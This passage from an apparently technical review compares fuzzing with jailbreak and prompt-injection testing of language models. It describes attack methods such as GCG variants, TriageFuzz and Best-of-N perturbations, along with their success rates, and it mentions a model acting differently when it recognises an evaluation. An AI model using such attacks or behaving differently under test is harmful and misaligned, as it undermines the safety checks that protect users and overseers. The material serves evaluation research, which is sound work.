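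More detailed feedback can make a fuzzer less efficient at finding bugs. Fioraldi reports this for fuzzers that treat every new value in memory as progress, because they soon have more inputs to explore than they can handle. His alternative first learns which relationships between variables usually hold, such as one being smaller than another, and then rewards inputs that break them. This improved the fuzzer's ability to find faults on some programs.

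Directed fuzzers try to reach a chosen piece of code, such as a recent change, by favouring inputs whose path through the program comes close to it. This signal has a similar weakness, because an input can be one branch away from the target and still need an exact value to take that branch.

### Spreading tests evenly

Adaptive random testing relies on a much simpler signal, the distance from earlier tests. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that several groups of researchers had noticed that the inputs that make a program fail tend to lie close together. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should be farther away. In the original version, the tester generates several candidates at random and runs the one farthest from the tests already run.

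Researchers published 140 papers on the idea between 2001 and 2017, but it requires a lot of computation. To choose each new test from ten candidates, the tester has to calculate ten distances for every test already run. That adds up to about 5 million distances for 1,000 tests and 5 trillion for a million. The method is therefore slowest when failures are rare and the tester most needs help.

In *Adaptive Random Testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) tested the method on 3,727 programs with planted faults and found it highly inefficient once they counted the time spent calculating distances between tests. On a small program that classifies triangles, plain random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when both methods ran the same small number of tests, the adaptive version was only slightly more likely to find a failure. They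 argue that the method looked good in earlier studies because those studies used simulations or programs that failed unrealistically often.

The signal here has some basis, since failures often cluster, but it gives too little information about where they are to justify the effort of using it. The same objection applied to dividing a program's inputs into classes without knowing which classes were likely to fail.

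### Random baselines for systems that learn

One study reported that reinforcement learning, combined with another search method, was better than random search at making a simulated self-driving car fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study, corrected a problem in how it measured collisions, and found that the advantage over random search disappeared.

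They suspected that parts of the reward were useless or contradicted each other, and that the learning algorithm was a poor fit because it had to divide continuous quantities, such as distance, into coarse steps. After they changed both, reinforcement learning outperformed random testing. The original failure therefore came from the reward and the algorithm they had used, and it doesn't show that guidance is useless for driving systems. They found the problem only because they had compared their method with random testing.

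Neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that become active on at least one test, has had a similar problem. Researchers introduced it as a counterpart to code coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, generated tests that deliberately increased neuron coverage. These tests found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of predictions.

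Code coverage has a logical connection to bugs that neuron coverage lacks. A fault in a line of code can't cause a crash until the line runs. A network's mistakes aren't located in particular neurons, so it can make a serious mistake using only neurons that earlier tests have already activated.

### What a better signal can do

GCG's gradient is a weak guide partly because of how GCG uses it. Li and colleagues combined their distance penalty with two other changes: their version favours the higher-ranked tokens on the shortlist, and it never measures the same string twice, which GCG does about 6% of the time. It needed 32,000 loss measurements per request instead of 256,000, and succeeded on an average of 78% of requests across five models, including 89% on Qwen3.5-4B, released in 2026. The reduction in measurements comes from all three changes together, so it can't be attributed entirely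 to the better ranking.

Changing the objective can also help. After finding that the gradient added almost nothing to the usual loss, Pandya and colleagues began their attack with a different loss, which measured how much of the model's attention went to the injected instruction, and finished with ordinary GCG. With 25 tokens to optimise, the success rate rose from 32.5% to 57.5% on a defended Llama 3 model and from 57.5% to 77.5% on a defended Mistral model. Both models were open, and the attack needs access to their internal workings.

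A signal can also come from another model. TriageFuzz, by Chen and colleagues, can use an open model to guide attacks on a closed one because models tend to agree about which prompts to refuse. When the researchers ranked prompts by refusal, estimated from the models' internal states, the rankings correlated at up to about 0.9 between most pairs of models. TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate with over 70% fewer queries than rival attacks, and succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4o with 25 queries each. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a signal that predicts refusal doesn't show whether the reply will be harmful.

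In software, the strongest evidence for guided search comes from bugs that fuzzing missed. *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (Google's Big Sleep team, 2024) describes how an AI agent found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, by studying a recent change to the code. The team then tried fuzzing and had not found the same error after 150 hours of processor time.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Growing Risk of LLM-Discovered 0-Days* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws in projects that people had fuzzed for years. One was in a library for making GIF images, written on the assumption that compressed data would never be larger than the original. Breaking that assumption takes a particular sequence of operations, so tests could run every line and branch of the library without triggering the flaw. Claude could work out the sequence from how the compression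 method works, information that neither random mutation nor code coverage provides.

### Checking the signal before relying on it

A tester can check whether a search signal works before using most of the budget on it. After k steps, the score should predict failures at least as well as it did at the first step, and failures should be more common.

For example, a tester could run five short searches on each of 20 requests, using different starting points. The tester saves the prompt and its score at the first step and again after 50 steps, then samples 20 replies to each saved prompt. A judge that was not used in the search should assess the replies, because otherwise the search may just have found prompts that fool the judge.

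The next step is to check whether, among the five prompts for each request, those with better scores fail more often. Comparing across requests is less reliable because the loss also depends on the length and wording of the opening the attack targets. If the scores predict failures well at the first step but badly after 50 steps, the search is probably improving the proxy while doing worse on the real objective. It would then be better to stop earlier and sample more replies.

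A control group can show whether the score causes any improvement. The tester makes 50 random swaps to each starting prompt and keeps them all, without looking at the score. Suppose 2% of replies are failures at the start, 8% after the guided search and 2.5% after the random swaps. The guided search has then raised the failure rate about fourfold, and very little of the gain comes from changing the text at random.

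The check needs little computation compared with the searches. The two sets of guided prompts need 4,000 replies, which take about as much computation as 43 GCG steps, while the searches take 5,000 steps. The control group adds another 2,000 replies.

A signal can pass this check and still not be worth the computation. If every request fails on 2% of plain replies, about 150 replies give a 95% chance of seeing a failure, while 50 GCG steps take as much computation as 4,600 replies. The signal is more useful on requests that almost never fail, but the check is harder to run on them because 20 replies will probably contain no failures. The tester could count non-refusals instead, but that would be another proxy.

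## What counts as a failure found

Two testers who run the same attacks on the same models can disagree about which attack is best because they count failures differently. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three open models using three kinds of judge. One attack translated each request into languages the models handle less well. It ranked first, with a 96% success rate, when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a failure, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model scored how specific and convincing each answer was. On Vicuna, the researchers read 50 replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

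No judge was consistently the strictest. A fine-tuned classifier gave the translation attack a 63% success rate but found no successes for DeepInception, where the language model found 37%. The researchers had no full set of human labels, so they couldn't tell which judge was right. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) adds that definitions of a successful jailbreak have become stricter, and recommends reporting results from more than one judge.

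### False alarms accumulate

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a fraction q of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm then follows the formula for repeated attempts, with q in place of p. If q is 0.1%, that chance is 63% in 1,000 harmless replies and more than 99.9% in 10,000. A judge that is right about 99.9% of harmless replies can therefore make a model appear to fail even when all its replies are safe.

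More attempts don't solve the problem. If a search stops at the first flagged reply, and the judge catches every real failure, the chance that the flag is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)q),

where p is the per-attempt success rate. N doesn't appear in the formula. With q at 0.1%, a flag is right 91% of the time if p is 1%, but only 1% of the time if p is 1 in 100,000.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that the same ceiling applies whenever someone resamples a model until an imperfect checker accepts the result. They had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a basic set of tests, and then used a more thorough set to find which accepted programs were wrong. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was independent of the last. Models solved the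 easy tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard tasks, where an accepted program was more likely to be wrong. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free.

Jailbreak tests have the same pattern. The requests that take the most attempts to produce a flag have the smallest p, so their flags are the least trustworthy, as Biroli's audit of the hardest requests showed.

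Hughes and colleagues dealt with false alarms in Best-of-N by filtering replies and then reading the flagged ones. The filters rejected replies of 50 words or fewer, replies that mostly repeated the request, and replies containing phrases that showed the model was trying to decode text garbled by the random alterations. The attack stopped at the first flagged reply, so the reviewers had to read at most one reply per request, or 159 for a run of up to 1.59 million attempts. Reading the flagged replies removes false alarms but can't recover harmful replies that the judge missed.

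For edited characters, Vega and colleagues counted a success only when at least three of 25 replies were flagged. This threshold reduced false alarms but missed 10% of real successes, up from none. A threshold also changes what the test measures. If a request fails on 4% of replies, 25 attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one failure, but only an 8% chance of producing at least three. Thresholds therefore work well for failures that recur, but discard many of the rare ones that repeated sampling is meant to find.

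*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Their false alarms raised the measured success rate of Best-of-N disproportionately. However, people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the result describes difficult cases. The judges would do much better over all replies, most of which are plain refusals. The difficult cases still matter most here, because flagged replies determine the success rate.

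Optimised attacks can benefit from a judge's mistakes too. Random variation triggers these mistakes by chance, but an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search, such as REINFORCE-GCG, may come to favour replies that the judge wrongly flags as harmful. The error rate q can then rise during the search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request and scaling down success rates by the share of flagged replies that people confirm as harmful. That share varies between attacks, so it has to be measured for each attack tested.

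### Failures that don't repeat

When a fuzzer crashes a program, the input it used can usually reproduce the crash (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*). A jailbreak found by random variation is harder to reproduce. Hughes and colleagues sent successful Best-of-N prompts another 100 times each at temperature 1. On average, text prompts worked again about 30% of the time, images 25% and spoken requests 15%. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most prompts worked either almost every time or almost never.

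The successful prompts were not just lucky, however. The 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far above the 0.6% for a single plain request. The comparison is rough, because the 0.6% covers every request and the 46% covers only those that Best-of-N broke.

An unreliable jailbreak is good enough for an attacker who needs one success and can retry. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. When the text itself is harmful, such as instructions for a weapon, the attacker can save the reply and never needs the prompt again.

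Rare failures also matter in a product with many users, and they are hard to investigate. If a prompt fails on 0.1% of replies, a developer who sends it 20 times to check a complaint has a 98% chance of seeing no failure.

Unrepeatable failures matter less when an attacker needs several successes in a row. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model complies with each 30% of the time, and one refusal ends the attempt. The whole task succeeds about six times in a million. Unrepeatable failures also matter less when an attacker gets only one try, for example because the target will read a planted email once or the provider closes accounts after a few suspicious requests. In these cases, the per-attempt success rate measures the danger better than ASR@N.

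*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse changed between runs with different random seeds. The rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt. Three may be enough to show what a model usually does, but it is far too few to find rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of replies, a test of three replies will miss it 97% of the time.

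### How useful the answers are

A model can comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. Hughes and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained relevant information, even if incomplete, because fragments can help someone cause harm. Zhang and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, under which the reply had to give specific details that someone could act on. In one set of tests on three open models, the stricter standard reduced the number of requests on which an attack succeeded, out of 100, from 67 to 24, 22 to 8 and 15 to 1.

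Random alterations might weaken answers because the model has to interpret the garbled request before answering, and a misreading carries through to the reply. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* provides some evidence from school maths problems. Qwen3.5-9B answered 84.5% of them correctly with clean text, 70.6% with random keyboard errors and 56.9% with one type of character swap. Adding filler words left its accuracy at 84.0%, so the garbling caused the loss, not the extra length.

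The effect of noisy text varies with the task and the model. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos reduced performance more on tasks that need several steps of reasoning than on simple classification. In one comparison in *LANTERN* (2026), Phi-3.5-mini lost 10.6% in accuracy with noisy text, while two other small models improved slightly. Noise may therefore spoil a complicated set of instructions but have little effect on an insult or a short fact.

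All three papers used questions that the models were willing to answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to know how much ability a model loses when an attack gets past its refusals. They made models refuse ordinary questions about maths and biology, jailbroke them and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is

(b − j)/b,

where b is the original model's accuracy and j is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it answers. Attacks with similar success rates had very different taxes. On Llama 3.1 70B, PAIR lost up to 91% of the model's accuracy on school maths problems, while filling the prompt with examples of compliance lost very little.

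This supports Vega and colleagues' suspicion that PAIR's lead over random alterations was overstated because PAIR rewrites requests. However, random variation doesn't have this advantage over every optimised attack. GCG leaves the request intact, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that GCG caused almost no loss of capability in any of the Claude models they tested.

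Across 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it used as much reasoning as possible. Losses across all the models averaged 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, so these figures apply to a careful attacker.

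Neither study tested Best-of-N's random noise. The closest comparison is with ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used. Like random noise, ciphers make the model decode a request before answering. Stronger models were better at decoding ciphers, so random noise probably degrades their answers less than it degrades those of weaker models. It probably still degrades them somewhat, since GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy on noisy text in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*.

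Repeated sampling can make up for some of this loss, because an attacker who gets many answers can use the best one if they can recognise it. Checking an answer to a maths problem is easy, but an attacker who can tell a working weapon design from a plausible mistake may not need much help from the model.

### Many failures, few kinds

A search can raise its success rate by repeatedly using one method that makes a model fail. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, when they used one model to write questions meant to provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. Both were versions of the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher.

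"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first sampled half a million questions independently from a fixed prompt, without using the chatbot's replies. This is undirected random variation over whole questions. About 3.7% of the questions (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The paper then trained the question writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when a classifier judged the chatbot's reply offensive. The failure rate rose to more than 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

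Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a search because the highest average reward comes from sending the single best question every time. Perez and colleagues counteracted this with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With ideal training, the probability of writing question x would be proportional to

π₀(x) e^(R(x)/β),

where π₀(x) is its original probability, R(x) is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty relative to the reward. The reward was −log(1 − c), where c is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Compare a question whose replies score 95% with one whose replies score 5%. At the weakest penalty they used, where β is about 0.43, ideal training makes the first question about 960 times more likely relative to the second. At the strongest, where β is about 0.67, the factor is 83. In practice, the weakest penalty produced the questions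 about invisibility, while the strongest produced questions about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers.

*No Offense Taken* (2023) repeated the experiment with smaller models. The table includes Self-BLEU, which measures how much the questions' wording overlaps, so higher values mean less variety.

| How the model wrote questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
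| From a fixed prompt | 1.7% | 37.0 |
| From a prompt with example questions | 14.7% | 39.5 |
| After fine-tuning on questions from the second method | 42.1% | 51.0 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 59.5 |

Adding examples to the prompt raised the failure rate almost ninefold with little loss of variety, but each later gain in the failure rate came with a much larger loss of variety. Perez and colleagues also found that adding examples, chosen to favour questions that had already caused failures, raised the failure rate and kept variety similar. A small amount of feedback can therefore be a good compromise between random sampling and full optimisation.

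*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that earlier reinforcement-learning methods often became repetitive, and that a later curiosity-driven method added rewards for novel questions to reduce this. But new wording doesn't guarantee a new kind of failure. Perez and colleagues looked for common causes by sorting the successful questions into 100 clusters with similar vocabulary. They found several patterns in the chatbot's replies, including insults to the user and discriminatory jokes from its training data.

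### Counting crashes as bugs

Fuzzing researchers have had the same trouble telling failures from kinds of failure. Klees and colleagues examined 32 fuzzing papers and found problems with the experiments in all of them. Most counted crashing inputs and used a rule of thumb to remove duplicates. A popular rule treated two crashes as different if their inputs took sufficiently different paths through the code.

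To test this rule, Klees and colleagues fuzzed an old version of the program cxxfilt and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that the rule counted as unique. They then applied the program's later patches to see which crashes each one fixed, and found that nine patches fixed them all. AFLFast, a modified version of the fuzzer AFL, had found many more "unique" crashes than the original but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs.

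Language models have no equivalent of this check, because developers can't usually remove one weakness without changing other behaviour. A developer could train a model to refuse one group of jailbreaks and see which others stop working, but that training might also make the model more cautious in general. Counts of distinct jailbreaks therefore depend on how the tester groups them.

Klees and colleagues also found that many researchers drew conclusions from too few trials. Nearly three-fifths of the papers appeared to compare single runs. On a program called nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, which would suggest AFL was better. Over 30 runs, however, the median was 400 for AFL and about 1,250 for AFLFast. In another comparison on nm, AFL led after six hours, but AFLFast led after 24 hours. Results also depended on the starting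 inputs. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes on nm when it began with an empty file and 24 when it began with a small set of real files.

They recommended 30 trials of 24 hours each and statistical tests. According to *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021), none of the studies it lists ran 30 trials.

Repeating a large jailbreak test is expensive too. Hughes and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in their results by randomly reordering the recorded attempts from a single run 100 times. This shows how much the order affects the success rate after, say, 100 attempts. It can't show how much a second full run would differ, because every order gives the same result once all the recorded attempts are included.

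### Attempts that aren't really different

ASR@N is also misleading if the N attempts are copies of one another, because 100 exact copies of an attempt are no more likely to produce a failure than one.

Zhang and colleagues found this fault in their own experiment. For each request, one arm sent the same prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the replies differed only because of small variations in how the hardware grouped and processed the calculations. The arm had in effect repeated a single attempt 100 times, but reading the replies didn't reveal this because each one was a genuine output of the model. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 in every arm and reran the whole experiment.

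As a check, they now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by the number of attempts, and taking the median over all requests. A value near 1 means nearly every reply was different, while 100 identical replies give 0.01. After the repair, the main tests scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low score is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove something is wrong, because a filter that blocks 100 different prompts may return the same standard refusal each time.

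A high score doesn't prove that the attempts were independent. In repeated runs with greedy decoding, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of replies were identical from one run to the next, but the verdict changed in just 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. A tiny numerical difference can change a word early in a reply, and therefore the wording that follows, without affecting whether the model refuses. A tester should therefore also record the temperature, the random seed and the number of distinct prompts, so that replies that differ only superficially aren't counted as independent attempts.

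## How to set a test budget and what a clean result supports

A test may find no failures because the system is safe or because the test was weak. If the tester drew the inputs at random from a stated distribution, the result puts an upper limit on how often the system fails on inputs from that distribution. An optimised attack that finds nothing gives no such limit, because nobody knows how likely the attack was to find an existing failure. For example, the weaker attackers that Kurakin and colleagues tried against Gemini 4 Argon found nothing where a stronger one succeeded.

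A successful optimised attack proves that a failure exists, but its success rate doesn't estimate how often users will meet that failure, because few users would send the inputs the attack uses.

An attack that finds nothing is some evidence of safety, and a tester can gauge how much by running the same attack on systems with known weaknesses. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious weakness. If the attack finds 90% of such weaknesses, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If it finds only 30%, the chance is still about 41%. This assumes that unknown weaknesses are about as easy to find as the known ones, which may be optimistic.

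### The rule of three

Suppose n independent attempts produce no failures. If the per-attempt success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is reasonably compatible with it, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n attempts can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. For 3,000 attempts, that limit is 0.1%. If p were any higher, a clean result would come up less than 5% of the time. A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces 3, which explains Hamlet and Taylor's figure of 4.6 million clean inputs for a failure rate of one in a million. If one of the 3,000 attempts produces a failure,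 the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%.

The limit applies only to inputs distributed like those in the test. As Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, random tests can support conclusions about reliability in use if the tester draws them from an accurate operational profile, the mix of inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is a jailbreak that works half the time. A sample of 3,000 prompts has a 97% chance of containing none of these jailbreaks, and the 0.1% limit is correct for ordinary use. If attackers then send the jailbreak in bulk, the distribution changes and the limit no longer applies.

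A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a choice it made. The audit covered the model's general behaviour, not jailbreaks in particular, and cheema adds that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changes or in which direction. Even prompts copied from real traffic may therefore give a misleading failure rate if something else in the set-up reveals the test.

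Several common practices make the true limit weaker than 3/n:

- A tester who draws 30 replies to each of 100 requests has made 3,000 attempts but has sampled only 100 requests. If some requests always fail and the rest never do, a clean result limits the share that fail to 3%, not 0.1%.
- Dividing 3,000 attempts equally among ten categories of harm leaves a limit of 1% for each category.
- If the judge catches only three-quarters of real failures, the limit rises by a third.
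- If a developer fixes the failures a test found and then runs the same prompts again, a clean result gives no limit at all, because the prompts are no longer a fresh sample.

The formula for repeated attempts also shows how much a clean random test protects against an attacker who uses the same method. Let x be the probability that none of n attempts at a request succeeds. If the tester and the attacker each make n attempts, the chance that the tester finds nothing and the attacker then succeeds is x(1 − x), which is at most 25% for any p. If the tester makes ten times as many attempts as the attacker, the chance is at most 3.5%. If the attacker makes ten times as many as the tester, it can reach 72%. None of these figures applies to an attacker who uses a different method.

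### Estimating what a test has missed

The rule of three uses only the number of attempts. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) showed that testers can also use statistics from ecology to learn from what they have already found. An ecologist who traps insects in a rainforest won't catch every species, but can use the catch to estimate how many are missing. That number is probably large if many species turned up only once, and small if nearly all of them turned up repeatedly.

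In Böhme's framework, each test input corresponds to one insect and each kind of program behaviour to a species. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next input will show a new kind of behaviour is

f₁/n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs. Alan Turing developed this method during the Second World War while working on the Enigma codes.

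The reasoning behind it is short. Suppose each input shows one kind of behaviour, and shows kind i with probability p_i. The probability that kind i turns up exactly once in n inputs is np_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves

Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1).

Each term is also the probability that the first n − 1 inputs miss kind i and the nth shows it. So on average, f₁/n equals the probability that the nth input shows a new kind, whatever the p_i are.

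Suppose a tester makes 2,000 random attempts on a language model, sorts the failures into kinds and finds 14 kinds that occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 14/2,000, or 0.7%, so finding one should take about 143 more attempts. If the developer fixed every known kind of failure without affecting the others, about 0.7% of attempts would still fail. Because 14 is a small count, chance alone could easily move the estimate by a quarter.

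Böhme tried the method on a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL against libjpeg-turbo, an image-reading library, and counted each path through the code as a kind of behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had followed 447 paths exactly once, which gave a Good–Turing estimate of about 7 in a million for the chance that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. AFL had found no crashes, and a crash would have counted as a new kind of behaviour, so the chance of a crash could not be higher than the chance of new behaviour. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the residual risk, but only for inputs that AFL could generate.

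He also estimated the number of undiscovered paths as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, f₂ was 70, which suggests that about 1,430 paths were missing on top of the 4,944 already found, for a total of about 6,370. By the end of the week, the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the first was about 18% too high.

The method is harder to apply to a language model that has not failed. With no failures, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, but this does not show that the model is perfectly safe. Böhme avoided this by sorting all behaviour, including harmless behaviour, into kinds. A tester could do the same with a model's replies, but the estimate would depend on how finely they were sorted. It is close to 100% if every difference in wording counts as a new kind, because nearly every kind then occurs once, and it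 is usually zero if the only kinds are refusing and complying. Until testers agree on how to group replies, the rule of three is the safer choice for a clean result.

### Why guided search distorts the estimate

The derivation assumes that each p_i stays fixed, but a greybox fuzzer changes these probabilities whenever it adds an input to the set it mutates. Suppose each generated input has a one in a billion chance of triggering a bug until the fuzzer finds a particular input to mutate, and a one in a thousand chance afterwards. Any estimate of the remaining risk made before then will be far too low.

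Böhme called this adaptive bias, and in 2018 he found that it shrank as a campaign went on and the estimates were still reasonably accurate. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme and Liyanage (2021) found that estimators designed for random fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in a guided campaign. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the allowable risk might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to actually reach that risk. The paper proposed two new classes of estimator to correct the underestimate.

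The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high when one input runs many new pieces of code at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth input is the first to enter a rarely used branch and runs about 1,000 new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the estimated probability is 10.21, which is impossible. They instead count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code seen only once. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their estimator's median error was a fifth of Good–Turing's. It also did better in guided fuzzing, where its error was up to ten times smaller.

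The same correction matters for AI agents, which may fail in several ways during one long task. If the 14 kinds of failure seen once had occurred across 9 of the 2,000 attempts, the estimate would be 0.45% instead of 0.7%.

Researchers don't yet know when estimates from a guided search become trustworthy. One proposal is to wait until the number of kinds seen once equals the number seen twice. In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues proposed testing this in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. They plan to compare guided and random fuzzing on real programs, then use generated programs in which they know how much code is reachable.

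Testers can avoid adaptive bias by separating the search from the measurement. After training an attacker model, they stop all learning and sample a new set of independent prompts from it. The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate then apply, but only to prompts from that attacker, not to those from users or other attackers.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets a tester concentrate on likely failures and still estimate how often they happen in ordinary use. The tester draws inputs from a search distribution that favours failures, then gives each failure a weight to correct for having favoured it. Let u(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use, q(x) its probability in the search, and F(x) equal 1 if x causes a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate from n inputs is

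(1/n) Σ [u(x)/q(x)] F(x).

If one prompt in a million causes a failure, a search distribution might raise that share to one in ten by making each failing prompt 100,000 times as likely to be drawn. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. In 1,000 prompts, the tester sees about 100 failures. Adding up their weights and dividing by the number of prompts gives 100 × 0.00001/1,000, which is the correct rate of one in a million. Plain random testing would need about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Uesato and colleagues used this kind of weighting to estimate their humanoid agent's failure rate.

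Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability that a random input would make a model choose a particular next token. They used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and each of eight kinds of input. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to be useful.

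One method uses gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, using steps adapted from GCG, so it can find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both gave better estimates than random sampling.

The random walk aims for a distribution proportional to

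u(x) e^(s(x)/T),

where s(x) is the model's score for the target token and T controls how strongly the search favours high scores. This has the same form as the formula for an ideally trained question writer in the work of Perez and colleagues. An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning could therefore serve as an importance sampler, provided the tester can calculate how likely each prompt is both from the attacker and in ordinary use. Wu and Hilton make the general point that any red-teaming method can be used this way if the tester can calculate the weights. That rules out human attackers, since nobody can say how likely a person was to write a given prompt.

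The estimate can still be badly wrong if the search rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose a second kind of failure occurs on one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, but on only one in a million prompts from the search. A test of 1,000 search prompts will almost certainly miss it and give a failure rate about 100 times too low. If one such prompt turned up, it would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate to about 10%. A simple precaution is to draw half the prompts from ordinary use and half from the search, and to calculate the weights for the mixture. No weight can then be higher than 2, so one prompt can't dominate the result. The tester still needs enough ordinary prompts to find the failures that the search rarely produces.

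Wu and Hilton also tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs without finding inputs that produce them. They split the model's internal state on each input into two parts, treated the parts as independent and recombined them across inputs. About 65,000 real samples give more than 4 billion combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. This method was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than random sampling. It might be the only option when searching for such an input is hopeless. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a secure hash function give a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate that output's probability.

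In these experiments, the model produced a single token, chosen without random sampling, from inputs whose tokens were independent of one another. Harmful replies are much longer, and real prompts are not random strings. The later forecasts by Jones and colleagues used more realistic prompts and answers but relied on extrapolation instead of weighting.

### What testers report in practice

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an early government example of testing with repeated attempts. CAISI staff used prompt injection to try to hijack agents running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25 attempts.

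If attacks had succeeded on 57% of attempts for every task, 25 attempts would have broken practically all of the tasks. The 20% of tasks left unbroken show that the success rate per attempt varied a great deal between tasks, so some attacks hardly ever worked however often CAISI repeated them. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because sending a harmless email and stealing a user's files have very different consequences.

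Tailoring the attack to the model raised the success rate more than repeating the attack did. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one, which CAISI developed with the UK AI Security Institute for this model, succeeded 81% of the time. The testers designed the new attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured them on another, so 81% is a fair estimate for similar tasks, even though an optimised search produced the attack.

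Human attackers are still useful against newer models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round, so when there are several models to check, it may help to start human testers on the most robust.

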